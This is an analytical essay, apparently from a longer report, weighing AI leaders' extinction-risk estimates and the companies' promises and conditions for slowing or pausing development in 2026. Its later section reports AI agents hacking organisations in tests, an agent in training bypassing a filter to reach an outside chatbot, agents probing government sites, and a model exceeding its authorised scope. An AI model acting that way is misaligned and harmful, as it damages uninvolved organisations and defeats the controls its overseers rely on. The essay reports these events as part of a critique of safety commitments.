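The other leaders have been less forthcoming. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, has put the risk "as high as 20%", which is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Hassabis said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that he has no p(doom) figure because any number would imply precision that does not exist, though he called the risk definitely above zero and probably not negligible. Altman has preferred to compare threats. In a 2015 blog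 post, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Even a small chance of extinction could justify that ranking, because it concerns importance rather than probability.

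### What the staff say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) collected replies from two colleagues who were staying. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that more senior employees are generally more worried.

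Hubinger named the harm, a period and a minimum probability, which is more than any leader did in the interviews above. He didn't state the conditions, so readers can't tell whether he assumed that companies would carry on as they are. "More than 10 percent" could also mean 11 percent or 90 percent. According to GDN Online, he did not explain how AI might kill everyone.

Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers of softening their words in the press to sound sensible while expressing fear in private. If this is true, a chief executive's "not all that high" is a less reliable guide to his beliefs than a colleague's post. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But nobody has published a survey of what the senior staff think. People who post about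 extinction are probably more worried than those who stay silent, and safety researchers choose their jobs partly because they are worried. The four also worked for the same company and presumably read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

The size of Coxon's audience adds nothing to the evidence either. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true.

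Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He gave no number, but his statement was one of the most useful that week because it named a condition that readers can check.

### What the missing terms hide

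The table gives each statement in the speaker's own words, except for Hinton's and Musk's, which are as journalists reported them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI.

| Speaker | Likelihood | Harm | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | Not given | Not given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Not given |
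| Amodei on CNN, September 2026 | "not all that high" | Things "go wrong", after a question about killing all humans | Not given | Very low on the right path, higher on the wrong one |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction or "catastrophe", depending on the report | Not given | Not given |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Not given | Not given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Not given |
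| Christiano, September 2026 | "I expect" | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | Not given | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |

It is unclear which harms Amodei's 25 percent covers. Axios explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar takes "really, really badly" to include severe misuse and threats to social systems. His two figures add up to 100 percent, with no separate figure for a future in which AI does a lot of good and a lot of damage. Most forecasters would expect some such mixture, so he must have counted mixed outcomes under one figure or the other, and readers do not know which. Quoting him as giving a 25 percent chance of extinction goes beyond what he said.

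The 25 percent also lacks a period. If a risk is the same every year, a total probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to an annual risk of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

| Period for a total risk of 25% | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.6% |
| 10 years | 2.8% |
| 30 years | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 0.3% |

If Amodei's figure covers ten years, it would mean a 1 in 35 chance of disaster each year, and if it covers a century, about 1 in 350. The period can also change when an estimate is paraphrased. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, but NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* paraphrased him as saying "within the next decade", which is ten years.

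The formula assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time, but the leaders expect it to rise as AI becomes more capable, which is why they think more time can help. If the danger comes from each new step in capability, as Amodei's argument for pacing implies, taking the steps more slowly and doing more safety work between them lowers the total risk. If it comes mostly from criminals using models that already exist, every extra year adds risk. A leader who calls for a slowdown should therefore say how much of his estimate comes from new capabilities and how much from the continued use of existing models.

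### One company's risk and everyone's

The figures in the table are about AI in general, so they combine the danger from the speaker's own models with the danger from everyone else's. A reader deciding whether to trust Anthropic needs those separately. Imagine three developers, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through its own models, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

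1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent

If one developer then made its own models perfectly safe but had no effect on the other two, the chance would fall only to 9.8 percent. That company could truthfully say that its models pose no danger, yet the public would still bear more than two-thirds of the original risk. When Amodei writes that "we can make them very small", he means what the builders of AI and the societies that govern it could achieve together, but a reader could easily mistake this for a claim about Anthropic.

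The risk reports that companies published in 2026 assess their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and rate the risk from misalignment in words such as "low". These ratings need not conflict with Hubinger's estimate. GDN Online reports that he too called the risk from existing models "low", but worried that AI might soon improve itself to the point of threatening humanity's existence.

Low risks can also add up. A developer that releases a new frontier model every two months will release 60 in ten years. If each had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, every report could fairly call the risk low, and the total over the decade would be

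1 − 0.998⁶⁰ = 11.3 percent

The constant 0.2 percent is only an illustration, since Hubinger expects the danger to grow. But a company that assesses its models one at a time can approve every one without ever assessing the combined risk of the series. Racing means building the whole series, so a chief executive's strategy essay is a natural place to state that risk.

### The "cosmic dice"

Amodei's main argument against such a total is that the risk depends on people's choices, which is also his argument against the cosmic dice in Part 2. He said on CNN that it was more illuminating to think of a fork in the road. NDTV reports his three branches: on the right path the chance of something going wrong is very low, on the wrong path it could be even higher than 10 percent, and if the industry goes too slowly it becomes very high, because the wrong people will control the technology.

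There is a good case for describing the risk as a fork rather than a single figure. A single figure can make people fatalistic, and in January Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling. Governments can also see from the fork what they can change, which they can't see from a figure like 25 percent.

But the choices are a reason to give several numbers, one for each path. Doctors know that the risk of lung cancer depends on whether people smoke, so they publish separate figures for smokers and non-smokers. Someone who has one figure for each path and the chance of taking each path can also recover the total:

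total risk = sum over all paths of (chance of the path × risk on that path)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 2 percent on the right path, 30 percent if the industry goes too fast and 40 percent if it goes too slowly. If the chances of the three paths are 50, 40 and 10 percent, the total risk is 1 + 12 + 4 = 17 percent. If they are 20, 60 and 20 percent, it is 0.4 + 18 + 8 = 26.4 percent. What Amodei said about each path therefore doesn't show whether the total is alarming, because that depends on how likely the right path is. He says the right path requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together. Since Trump and China both rejected the slowdown, such cooperation must look less likely than it did when he spoke.

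Amodei can reasonably say that he does not want to predict his own choices, because he is still making them. But people outside the companies can't choose how carefully Anthropic trains its next model or whether Altman keeps his word, so they need to know how likely the developers are to take a given path.

### The case against numbers

Hassabis's worry about false precision is the simplest reason for not giving a number. No one has built superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Axios observes that people inside an AI company may use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public takes it as a safety warning.

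Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a stronger case. It claims no special knowledge of AI, but draws on its writers' long experience of separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic claims. That experience taught them to examine the pathways to a catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that seem precise. This counts heavily against Musk's "as high as 20%", which he gives without a pathway or a calculation. It counts less against an estimate that shows its workings, and Amodei's swarm warning could become such an estimate if he added a likelihood for each step.

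Estimates also lose their context when others repeat them. Axios gives Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg gives the same range as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. A chief executive who expects journalists to drop the conditions he attaches to an estimate has a reason not to give one. Axios notes that some people saw Hubinger's estimate as a communications disaster, and others saw it as fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic's share sale.

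None of this makes words safer. Newspapers can drop the context of "serious risk" too, and the phrase was vague before they did. An author who doesn't know whether the chance is 5 or 30 percent can write "5 to 30 percent", which tells readers both the size of the danger and how unsure he is. The UN's climate panel publishes a key to its vocabulary, in which "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. Companies could do the same for "low". A complete estimate need not be long:

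> If frontier developers go on as they are, we think there is a 5 to 30 percent chance that AI will kill more than a million people by the end of 2036. If they slow down as we propose, we think it is 2 to 15 percent. About a fifth of the risk in each case comes from our own models.

The figures are invented, but an essay could contain such a paragraph. Experts could dispute it, and readers could compare it with next year's version.

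Uncertainty doesn't favour carrying on either. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) restates his conclusion that the driver should stop, not just slow down. His argument needs no probability, only that the drop is fatal and could be anywhere. Amodei would reply that other developers are heading the same way and that people need the medicines AI could help produce. That may be a good reply, but it weighs one danger against another, and nobody can do that well without some idea of how large each one is.

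### What other industries tolerate

Anthropic has invited the comparison with other dangerous industries. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) scorns the company's warnings as marketing, but notes that it has proposed a system like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Regulators like the FAA publish how much risk they will accept.

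- In aviation, the FAA's guidance for large aircraft says that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.
- In nuclear power, American regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.
- In British industry generally, the Health and Safety Executive's guideline for the public is a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year from any one hazard.

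The nuclear benchmark and Hubinger's figure imply similar annual probabilities of very different harms. The United States has a little over 90 reactors, so the benchmark implies roughly one damaged core a century across the country, or about a 1 percent chance each year. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly over ten years, comes to slightly more than 1 percent a year. But his figure is for the death of everyone, while a reactor's containment is meant to keep a damaged core from harming the public, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly.

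The British guideline is the easiest to compare with Hubinger's estimate, because both concern a person's chance of being killed. A risk of just over 1 percent a year is about a hundred times the limit. That ratio is only as reliable as Hubinger's judgement, since his estimate has no evidence behind it that outsiders can examine and is much weaker than an engineer's calculation. Even if he had overestimated the danger tenfold, though, the risk would still be about ten times the limit.

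Defenders of the companies can answer that aircraft and power stations offer far smaller benefits. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that Amodei expects AI to help cure. A 1 percent annual risk of killing 8.2 billion people means an average of about 82 million deaths a year, so a drastic reduction in disease could offset a large part of it. But if AI came more slowly, the sick might still be cured later, while extinction would also end every future generation. The British limit already allows for benefits, since it applies to risks imposed on people in the wider interest of society. To meet it for ten years, the total chance of AI killing everyone would have to stay below about 0.1 percent. If that is what Amodei means by "very small", he is claiming that the right choices can cut the risk to less than a hundredth of the lowest figure his own head of alignment science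 would give.

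## Conditions for slowing or stopping

A leader who keeps building AI while his own staff put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent should tell readers what would make him stop. OpenAI has published promises about when it would slow or stop since 2018, and Anthropic has since 2023. Both companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, so readers can compare the promises with what happened. A complete promise states what triggers it, how the trigger is measured, who decides, what the company will do, and how it will prove that it did so.

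### OpenAI's early promises

The oldest promise to stop is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This clause is more definite than much of what followed, since it specifies a probability, a period and a drastic action. But Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that OpenAI had not said who would estimate the chance, what would count as AGI, or which projects were safety-conscious. If OpenAI does the judging, it can always conclude that a rival's chance is only 45 percent, or that the rival isn't careful enough to deserve help. In January 2026 Amodei, whose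 company presents itself as the safety-conscious one, wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. "Could be" does not necessarily mean a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI could carry on without breaking the clause. Altman has since published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less concerned with a future AGI and more with present problems.

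In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI wrote that the balance between benefits and harms of releasing models "could shift", in which case it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. It named some of the harms, including misuse and a faster race, but didn't say how large they would have to be to change its plans. The promise also covers only the release of models, so OpenAI could keep it by holding new models back while training stronger ones in private. That would lead to the sudden transition it said it wanted to avoid.

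OpenAI's 2023 essay also calls for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, declare a model safe to release or withdraw one from use. Naming these actions is useful, but OpenAI left the conditions that would trigger them to whoever would write the standards. It wrote that independent review before training might become important "at some point". On the scale from absent to checkable, both the Charter's promise and the 2023 essay's rate as "gestured at".

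A month after the essay, an open letter asked all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Inc. Russia, Altman objected that the letter lacked most technical nuance and did not explain where a pause was needed. His objection may have been fair, but the letter specified a threshold, an action and a minimum length, while OpenAI's essay specified none of these for its own training runs.

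### Checkpoints and waiting periods

Amodei's conditions became more detailed in September 2026, when he sketched a set of checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Checkpoints have an advantage over a fixed delay because each company waits only until it solves its safety problems.

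In Part 2, Amodei added two measures that Anthropic would take on its own and a longer wait that he wants the law to impose on everyone. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers agree on thresholds.

| Measure, 2026 | Trigger | Measure of the trigger | Decider | Action | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
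| Checkpoints (Amodei, September) | A model reaches a defined capability threshold | Tests of what the model can do | Companies jointly, with government support | Hold the model back until there is evidence that it is safe | Embedded evaluators |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic, November) | A new model "advances the frontier of capabilities" | Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic | Keep the model out of research on more capable successors | Anthropic's word, unless evaluators report on it |
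| Delay of at least six weeks (Anthropic, November) | Anthropic raises its standards for the next model | Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic | Start training in January or later | Anthropic's own dates |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei, November) | A model has "significantly greater capabilities" | For the law or an agency to define | Congress, then an agency | Keep the model out of work on its successors | Outside auditors and evaluators |
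| Shared thresholds (OpenAI, November) | A model reaches a threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Not named | Show adequate safeguards before going further | Not named |

The 14-day wait is the most definite promise that either company makes in these essays, because Anthropic would clearly break it by putting a new model to work on its successor any sooner. Amodei calls the wait "a first small step" and an experiment. But it is a limit on using AI to improve AI, and in September he had warned that developers could get around such limits more easily than tests of a model's behaviour. He may have chosen it because it doesn't depend on tests that researchers have yet to invent.

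Tech Trenches identifies the most likely way around the rule, which is that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. Even an honest company would find this distinction hard to make. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that treating safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, because progress on one often depends on the other. If a model finds a flaw in Anthropic's training software during the first two weeks, fixing it might make the next model both safer and more capable.

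Under the proposed law, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and regulators could block training, internal use or release where they judged the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is the only condition in the essays that would let an outsider stop a developer that wanted to continue. Karpf, who objects to leaving the pace to Amodei, should prefer it to the voluntary measures. But it is a proposal to Congress, and Amodei has not said that Anthropic will observe the longer wait if Congress does not act.

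OpenAI's thresholds have a more technical measure. Perplexity is a standard way of scoring how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next at position *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. At 50 percent, the perplexity is 2, and lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figure is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that spends an hour on step-by-step reasoning before answering can be far more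 dangerous than one that answers at once, even if both predict text equally well.

OpenAI does not say where the first threshold lies, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it without safeguards. Altman and Brockman concede that applying the criteria will take judgement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They do say that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is sensible, because a developer that cannot monitor its model cannot verify the other safeguards either.

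Altman and Brockman also write that if building superintelligence required giving up human control, they would prefer not to build it. Like Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe building was possible, this condition depends on what the company believes at the time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman saying that society must soon decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but society does not yet have a way to make that decision.

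### Häggström's arithmetic

Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in fog, but after reading Part 2 he thought 85 km/h was closer. To show why, he supposed that Anthropic was six generations of models away from the point where it could no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world, and that no progress happened during the waits. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months.

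He calculated that figure only for the voluntary wait, but the same multiplication works for the longer waits. The table includes a rival proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

| Proposal | Wait per generation | Wait over six generations | Most generations in a year |
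|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days | 360–540 days | 4–6 |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | 4.5 years | 1.3 |

The last column shows the most model generations each wait would allow in a year, assuming that each model has to help build the next one and that everything except the wait takes no time. Anthropic's own wait would allow 26, so it would hardly restrain recursive self-improvement, while the wait of 60 to 90 days would restrain it considerably.

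The 84 days are also a maximum. Anthropic can keep using its older model during the wait, so research slows down but does not stop. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days, and six waits delay it by 42. If the model makes research only a quarter faster, six waits delay it by about 17 days. If the model doubles the speed and each wait lasts the legal maximum of 90 days, six waits delay research by 270 days instead of 540. Häggström acknowledged that he was being generous on this point. He also set aside the possibility that improvements might accumulate during a wait and take effect all at once afterwards, which would reduce the gain further.

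The formula supports Amodei on one point. The more a new model speeds up research, the more progress is lost with each day of waiting, so a waiting period slows research least when AI contributes little and most when it contributes a lot. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would not adjust in this way. But a waiting period works only if it is long enough to matter, and two weeks probably isn't.

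Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and the others will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. But by Amodei's own figures, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six waits of 90 days would set Anthropic back by up to 18 months, more than any lead it has. Even the 84 days that Häggström finds trivial would use up most of a three-month lead over OpenAI. A delay that gives humanity very little extra time can still be a large commercial sacrifice, and Amodei mostly writes about the commercial sacrifice.

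### The six-week delay

Amodei defends the delay to Anthropic's next model with the same comparison. The company is moving the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six weeks "substantial" because competitors are so close. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the lead over an American rival. It is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese models.

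The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's speed. Some weeks earlier, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as 104 weeks did at the old speed. Even if the delay halted all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, the year would still bring 46 × 2 = 92 weeks' worth. The delay would therefore cancel less than a quarter of the acceleration. METR's researchers attributed much of that acceleration to help from AI.

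How Anthropic uses the time also matters. According to Mathur, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, including some senior technical leaders, and has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Finishing the defences first makes sense, because thieves can steal a model as soon as part of it exists. But a company could move staff without delaying anything, so the number moved does not show that six weeks were necessary.

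Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This is a stopping condition of sorts, with a date for a decision, but Anthropic makes that decision itself and "satisfied" could mean almost anything. The blog Tech Trenches complains that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the work that has to be finished. It had described an earlier Anthropic pledge, from June, as one that applied only if every rival did the same and so never had to be kept. The six-week delay does not depend on what rivals do, which is a real improvement.

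### What the companies' own policies add

Most frontier developers also have a safety framework, which can be more specific than an essay. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks share commitments to halt a model's development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. On paper, these commitments specify when a developer would act on the essays' general promises and what it would do.

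Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of these policies. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and committed the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. At the time, this was the firmest stopping condition any of the three companies had published, and much firmer than anything in OpenAI's 2023 essay.

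In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before reaching it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had revised its policy in October 2024 and that the revised version included capability thresholds for ASL-4. The revised version lacked the detailed warning signs promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

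Some thresholds became more specific in the meantime. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the spring 2025 version of the policy, under which Anthropic would add protections if a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or speed up the company's progress too much. METR's estimate of a doubling in 2026 is the sort of evidence the last threshold was meant to catch, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic crossed that threshold, because the two measures differ.

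The largest change came in February 2026. Semafor (February 2026), in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. The change may have been honest, since a company that would not pause while level with its rivals should say so.

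If three companies all adopt the lead condition, the two that are behind never have to pause, and the leader has to pause only while its lead is significant. If all three are level, nobody has to pause, even though companies have the least time for safety work in a close race. A leader that is three months ahead has to pause for at most about three months. The length of the pause therefore depends on the size of the lead, when it ought to depend on how long the safety work takes.

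That policy was in force when Amodei wrote both autumn essays. The six-week delay may apply the policy, if Anthropic considers a few months a significant lead, or it may go beyond it. Amodei doesn't say which, and this makes Part 2 harder to judge.

Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These checks are reasonable, but OpenAI applies all of them itself, and its standard can still fall to just above that of the least careful competitor.

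In September 2026 Altman took a stricter position. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he wrote that no competitive pressure between American companies should justify recklessness or letting capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring. This statement is hard to reconcile with the clause, and the policy deserves more weight until OpenAI removes the clause. Axios had reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026) that a revision was coming.

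Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company wrote that if a model approached such a level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, so the company could comply without ever pausing. The third version, from September 2025, added levels for harmful manipulation and addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before some large uses of models inside the company as well as before release. Covering internal use strengthens the framework where it was weakest, since a dangerous model can do harm without being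 released, but the reviewers still work for Google.

The February 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework said that whether the company adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend, in some form, on what rivals do. The essays discuss the danger more frankly than the policies do, but the conditions on the companies' promises appear in the policies.

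### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and September. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI suspended the training of one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and reward, which can also teach it to cheat tests. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, and said in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that the run had restarted on 28 August. Two weeks after that date, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described the run as reportedly on hold, though the newspaper had no way to check.

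Brockman later said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic's pause was quieter. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed 141,000 test runs and, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. After an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in a test the previous May. KTVU's list of the summer's events includes no pause by Google, but this is only weak evidence that Google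 didn't pause.

In the next round, in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot ("OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", September 2026). The Associated Press linked it to agents' probing of American government sites that summer ("OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...", September 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

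OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and stopped any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with limits on its hacking abilities. The framework probably influenced the decision, although OpenAI restricted the work instead of halting it.

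Otherwise, the published conditions predicted very little. Most concerned capabilities measured in planned tests, but the pauses followed things that models had actually done, often to organisations uninvolved in the tests. None of the essays had listed an agent escaping from its test environment as a reason to halt training. OpenAI's 2023 sentence about the shifting balance is consistent with the pauses, but would have been equally consistent with continuing.

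The companies made every decision themselves. OpenAI said it would end the September pause when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and Anthropic's condition for January had the same form. Neither gave outsiders a way to tell when its condition had been met. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI had made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. This supports their case for shared thresholds and explains why no company wants to be the only one with a binding condition.

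Still, the pauses are better evidence of willingness to stop than anything in the essays, because OpenAI more than once gave up training time on its most valuable products when no law required it to.

### Promising to act later

Alexander's main objection in 2023 was to the timing of OpenAI's promises. He imagined ExxonMobil publishing a statement that promised to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Environmentalists would wonder whether that would happen at any single moment, and whether an oil company would ever recognise it. They would also notice that the company planned to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander conceded that OpenAI had a better case than ExxonMobil, because early chatbots did little harm in themselves. But he argued that they "burn timeline", meaning they shorten the time left to learn how to control more dangerous systems.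 Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left from twenty years to eight, though Alexander thought they had somewhat overreacted.

He also set out the best arguments for acting later. Researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a developer with a two-year lead should use that lead shortly before the dangerous models arrive. Racing now might use up the easy improvements, so that later progress would have to wait for more computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. And an early accident that frightened people without killing many might prompt a serious response while there was still time.

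The Hugging Face attack was an accident of that kind, and it did change minds. Altman said he had never experienced a safety incident so acutely, and Amodei turned to pacing. This is evidence in the companies' favor. Alexander's doubts about the lead have held up better. He had observed that each supposed leader soon had several competitors close behind, and in 2026 Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months, so by his estimate none of them has a two-year lead to use.

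Alexander's figures suggest that racing brought superintelligence 12 years closer. If slowing down now recovers the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, each recovered year must be as valuable as six to 12 lost years for the bargain to be worthwhile. Racing by these companies surely caused only part of the 12-year shift, so the true ratio is lower. Amodei might accept it anyway, since he thinks alignment researchers could learn little from the models of 2023. But one researcher told Alexander at the time that the argument for acceleration had made sense five years earlier and no longer did. If models were already useful to alignment researchers by 2023, the bargain was probably a bad one.

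The other reply is that nobody can write a good stopping condition for a danger that isn't understood. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that premature rules, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards too early, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, and that research thorough enough to settle the matter could take decades. He therefore favours "if-then commitments", promises that "if a model can do this, we will do that", published early and improved with use, much as software companies release a rough first version. He accepts that these commitments will be vague and poorly justified at first. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, so he is not a neutral judge of its policies, though his argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

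He suggests that critics should look less at the rigour of the first draft and more at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. By that test Anthropic's record is mixed. It has revised its policy often and in public, and it made some thresholds more precise. But the two revisions that mattered most for stopping removed promises to define ASL-4 fully before reaching ASL-3 and to pause. A looser second draft is not proof of bad faith, since the first may have been too strict. But if it was, Anthropic should be able to say what it learned about the danger that made the old promise unnecessary. Semafor's report on the 2026 change suggests that the reason was competitors instead.

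Karnofsky's reply is strongest for dangers that have not appeared yet, and it loses force once something has happened. A developer doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to write down what it did in July and August 2026 and promise to do it again:

> If our agents attack any organisation that we did not ask them to attack, we will stop, within 24 hours, all training that gives models access to tools. An outside evaluator will decide when that training can resume and will publish the reasons.

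## Answers to critics and to people outside the race

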